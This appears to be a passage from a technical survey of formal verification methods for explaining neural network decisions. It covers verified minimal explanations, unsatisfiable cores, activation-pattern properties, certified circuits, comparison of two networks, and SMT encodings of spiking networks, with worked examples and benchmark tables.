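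A formula can also describe an intervention. To test whether the output at (−1, +1) depends on neuron 2, we replace the equation h2 = Sign(s2) with h2 = +1, which changes h2 from −1 to +1. The sum z falls to −2 and the output flips, so the output does depend on neuron 2. Reversing neuron 1 instead raises z to 2 and leaves the output at +1.

The same query can cover every input. Reversing neuron 2 changes the output exactly when neuron 1 returns +1, which happens for three of the four inputs, and a solver can prove this by showing that there are no exceptions. This is a causal claim, and the user has to write the intervention into the formula because an ordinary robustness query doesn't contain one.

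### Which inputs are enough

Several tools use many such queries to explain a single decision. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives the usual definition of a minimal sufficient explanation. It is a set of input features whose values, when held fixed, guarantee the network's answer under any permitted change to the other features. The set is minimal if removing any one feature from it breaks the guarantee.

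Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, find such a set with Marabou. They begin with every feature fixed and go through them one at a time:

1. The tool lets the next feature vary by up to ε, together with all the features it has already released.
2. If Marabou proves that the label cannot change, the feature stays released.
3. If Marabou finds an input with a different label, the feature returns to its original value and becomes part of the explanation.

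For the XOR network at (−1, −1), releasing x1 allows the input (+1, −1), which flips the output. Releasing x2 allows (−1, +1), which also flips it, so the explanation contains both inputs.

The method needs one verifier call per feature, and it produces an example of a changed label for each feature it keeps. VeriX starts with the features that affect the network's score least. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, this order gave explanations of 180.6 pixels on average, compared with 294.2 for a random order. The table compares Marabou with DeepPoly, a convex relaxation, inside the same procedure. Digit pixels could change by 5% and traffic-sign pixels by 0.5%.

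| Images | Marabou: pixels kept | Marabou: time | DeepPoly: pixels kept | DeepPoly: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 180.6 | 175 s | 330.8 | 106 s |
| Traffic signs | 357.0 | 854 s | 385.2 | 858 s |

Both explanations carry a valid guarantee. But DeepPoly may keep a pixel only because its bounds are too loose to prove that the pixel can be left out, so its explanation may be larger than necessary.

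Releasing pixels one by one is slow, and checking them separately does not show that they can be released together. *FAME* notes that two features may each be irrelevant on their own and still change the answer together. It therefore uses CROWN's linear bounds to calculate the most each pixel could add to a wrong label's score relative to the correct label's. These amounts can be summed, so the tool can release a group of pixels at once if the total is too small to raise any wrong label's score above the correct label's.

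On a convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME's explanations averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, kept 338 features and took 185 seconds. On a fully connected network for the same signs, VeriX+ produced smaller explanations than FAME (313 features versus 333), but FAME was still about ten times faster.

Larger networks are much harder. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query. A standard explanation of a colour photograph took more than seven hours on average and kept about 731 features. The verifier never found a changed label, so every feature was kept because a query had timed out.

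They therefore propose a definition that separates the features with a known counterexample from those the verifier could not decide. Undecided features remain free to vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. With this change, an explanation took about 1.8 hours and contained 467 features with a counterexample and 266 undecided ones, averaged over only three images.

Sufficient explanations hold for every permitted change, which no single trace can establish. However, they describe only inputs and outputs and don't isolate causes. The counterexample that leads the tool to keep a pixel may also change any pixel the tool released earlier, so the label may have changed because of several pixels together.

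### Which neurons a proof needs

The same procedure can examine dependencies inside the network if it releases neurons instead of pixels. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of a formula's constraints that cannot all be satisfied together. It is minimal if removing any one constraint makes the rest satisfiable. FAME notes that minimal explanations are a special case in which only the constraints that fix the input features can be removed.

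To find out why the XOR network returns +1 for (−1, +1), we fix the input and add the false statement y = −1, which makes the formula unsatisfiable. We then delete the constraint that defines neuron 1, so h1 can be +1 or −1. Since h2 is still −1, z = −h1 + 1 is at least 0 and the output is still +1. The contradiction remains, so the unsatisfiable core can leave out neuron 1, but it must include neuron 2, the output neuron and both inputs.

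A firing sequence for this input contains every step of neuron 1, although the result would have been the same without them. The core omits these steps, so in this respect the solver reveals more about the decision than the firing sequence does.

Minimal cores aren't always unique. If an output neuron follows the majority of three hidden neurons and all three return +1, any two of them are enough to fix the output, so there are three minimal cores. Which core a solver finds depends on the order in which it tries deletions, and each deletion may require another solver call.

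A proof of unsatisfiability also shows which constraints the solver used. When the ReLU pair's neurons are both active, for example, a proof can consist of a list of multipliers for the equations:

(y − a1 + a2) + (a1 − s1) − (a2 − s2) + (s1 − x) − (s2 − x) = y.

Every bracket is 0, so y must be 0, which contradicts y > 1/4. Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou. A proof for a whole ReLU network needs an argument like this for every case in the search. Anyone can check the multipliers by adding up the equations, and any equation with a multiplier of 0 was not used in the argument for that case.

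Verifiers that split neurons into cases produce a similar record. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as a tree in which each node fixes the signs of some pre-activations. Every branch of a successful proof ends in a set of signs for which the bounds prove the property. The paper reports tree sizes between 163 and 2,535 for five networks, using α,β-CROWN.

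Such a tree shows where the verifier had to split into cases, which is not quite the same as where the network makes its decision. A different splitting rule or a tighter relaxation would give another tree for the same network and property.

### Patterns of hidden neurons

Some properties connect the hidden neurons directly to the output. In the XOR network, three of them describe everything the hidden layer can do:

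- If h1 = −1, the output is +1.
- If h2 = −1, the output is +1.
- If both are +1, the output is −1.

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) looked for neuron patterns that guarantee a ReLU network's answer. A pattern specifies which of a chosen group of neurons are on and which are off, and Reluplex checks whether every input that produces the pattern leads to the same answer. If a pattern includes all the neurons that feed into its members, the inputs that match it form a convex set. Patterns in a single later layer usually cover many more inputs because they combine several such sets.

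To find candidates, the researchers ran one ACAS Xu network on 384,221 inputs and recorded which neurons were on. They then trained decision trees to predict the advice from the neurons in each layer, which took about 45 seconds per layer. One pattern in the fifth layer matched 109,417 of the inputs, all with the advice "clear of conflict". After two rounds of adding neurons to the pattern, Reluplex proved the rule within five minutes.

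A verifier can also use these rules to split a proof into two stages. To show that every input in a set A gives an output in a set B, it first proves that every input in A produces a certain pattern, then that the pattern always leads to an output in B. For one property, the first stage took two minutes and the second five, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof.

The middle step partly explains how the result arises, because it specifies a state of the hidden layer that every input in A reaches on the way to B. But the explanation is long here, since the pattern had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. For two other properties, the researchers could not find a single pattern that covered all the relevant inputs.

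They also reduced a rule to the input values it needed. For one pattern in the second layer, they found that the speeds of the two aircraft were irrelevant when the distance and the two angles had certain values. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and said they had not known it before.

Later work uses activation patterns to enlarge the region a proof can cover. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that the regions verifiers can certify around reference images are usually too small to contain test images, and proposes specifying inputs by the hidden neurons they activate instead. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest such pattern that still allows a proof. It reports that far fewer neurons can be enough and that the verified regions can grow by several orders of magnitude.

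That paper describes its patterns as a way to inspect "potential causal links" between neurons and robustness. The links are only potential because a proven pattern is a value dependency that holds for all inputs, and a neuron can reliably indicate an answer without affecting it.

### Certifying an intervention

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) comes closer to identifying causes. It studies circuits, the parts of a network that researchers believe are responsible for a particular behaviour. The standard test is an intervention called patching, in which researchers keep the circuit running, replace all other activations with fixed values such as 0, and check whether the output stays nearly the same. Most methods run this test on a sample of inputs.

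Hadad and colleagues use a verification query to compare a full network with a patched copy. They place the two side by side, give both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to check that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ anywhere in the input set. Starting with the whole network, they remove components one at a time and keep each removal that passes the check. The components are single neurons for the digit dataset and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

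The table compares these circuits with circuits found by the same procedure but tested only on samples. The third column gives the share of sample-tested circuits that stay within the tolerance throughout the input set.

| Images | Components: sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that hold | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Colour photographs | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
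| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

Sampling took less than half a second on average. All the certified circuits hold because the method rejects any removal it cannot prove safe. Most of the sampled circuits fail somewhere nearby even though they are only slightly smaller, which is a more informative result.

Replacing values with 0 is somewhat arbitrary, since a neuron may never output 0 in normal operation. A second version of the test gives the patched copy every combination of values that the removed components can produce for inputs in the set. Fifty-eight percent of the digit circuits found by patching with 0 passed this test. Certified circuits of about the same size took 715 seconds each.

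A certified circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but other circuits may be too. Removing components one by one can also stop before reaching a smaller valid circuit. Hadad and colleagues give a Boolean example with three components in which removing any one changes the output, but removing a particular pair does not, because the two cancel each other out. They prove that this cannot happen when adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid.

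These are ordinary vision networks, not BNNs, of the size used in verification competitions. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) states that the queries needed for provable explanations in general do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Its own method needs far fewer queries, but only for networks that process each input feature separately and add the results.

The experiments are still relevant to both families in the Newcastle claim, because α,β-CROWN combines convex relaxation with splitting. The relaxation only needs bounds tight enough to prove the particular statement about the intervention, not an exact representation of each event dependency. Splitting can tighten those bounds.

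### Where two networks diverge

Hadad and colleagues' encoding already compares a network with a part of itself in one query. Katz and colleagues encoded two copies of a network in 2017, and QEBVerif bounds the difference between a network and its quantised version layer by layer. This work weighs against Chan and colleagues' strongest claim, that constraint-based verifiers "cannot express" where two trained BNNs diverge.

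A formula can also compare hidden neurons. Suppose a second BNN is identical to the XOR network except that both of neuron 2's input weights are +1. Let h2 and h2′ be neuron 2's activations in the XOR network and the second BNN, and let y and y′ be the two networks' outputs.

| x1 | x2 | h2 | h2′ | y | y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
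| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If we encode both networks with shared inputs and require y ≠ y′, a solver can return the input (−1, −1), along with every activation in both networks. Adding h2 = h2′ makes the formula unsatisfiable, and so does requiring h2 ≠ h2′ and y = y′ instead. These two results prove that, for every input, the outputs differ exactly when neuron 2's activations differ. Comparing a pair of firing sequences could establish this for only one input at a time.

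In deeper networks, the query can require all activations to match through a certain layer and at least one to differ in the next, which locates the first layer where they diverge. Constraint solvers can therefore express this question, although the formula is about twice as large as for one network and the solver may take much longer.

A harder problem, which no solver removes, is that two separately trained networks may perform the same computation with different neurons. If we swap the two hidden neurons of the XOR network, together with their weights, the function stays the same, but a neuron-by-neuron comparison still shows a difference for two of the four inputs. Someone has to decide which neurons correspond before we can say where the networks differ, and a hidden layer of 100 neurons has 100! possible pairings.

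Comparing firing sequences has the same difficulty, because each transition belongs to a particular neuron. Chan and colleagues list comparing two networks as future work, so there is no Petri-net result yet to compare with the solver's.

### When events have times

Constraint solvers can also represent order if the formula has variables for it. For the XOR network, we could give each step a finishing time that must be later than those of the steps it depends on. A solver would then confirm that either hidden neuron can finish first and that the output neuron always finishes last. The wiring already implies both facts, so the extra variables add little.

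Timing has a larger role in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, or spikes. In a simple model with discrete time steps, each neuron has a potential u that changes according to

u(t) = λ·u(t−1) + w1·x1(t) + … + wn·xn(t),

where xi(t) is 1 if input i spikes at step t and 0 otherwise, and λ determines how much of the old potential remains. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and its potential returns to 0.

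For example, a neuron might have threshold 2, λ = 1, a starting potential of 0 and two inputs, A with weight +2 and B with weight −2. Each input spikes once, at step 1 or step 2. If A comes first, the potential reaches 2 and the neuron spikes. If B comes first, the potential falls to −2 and then returns to 0. If they arrive together, they cancel. The neuron spikes exactly when A comes before B, even though the total input is 0 in every case.

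An SMT encoding can capture this by unrolling the network over time, creating a separate copy of every neuron's variables for each step and linking each copy to the one before. The query "can the neuron spike if A does not come before B?" is then an ordinary formula. It is unsatisfiable, so in every permitted run the neuron spikes only if A comes before B.

The computation required grows with the length of the run. A network of 100 neurons over 50 steps needs 5,000 binary variables just to record which neuron spikes when, and these have up to 2^5,000 (about 10^1,505) combinations. If each neuron can spike at most once, it has only 51 options (one of the 50 steps, or never), which reduces the total to about 10^171.

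The network's equations rule out most of these combinations, so the figures are upper limits and don't predict a solver's running time. Halving the step length to represent timing more precisely doubles the number of copies needed for the same run. A proof also applies only to the steps in the formula, so a proof for 50 steps does not exclude an unwanted spike at step 51.
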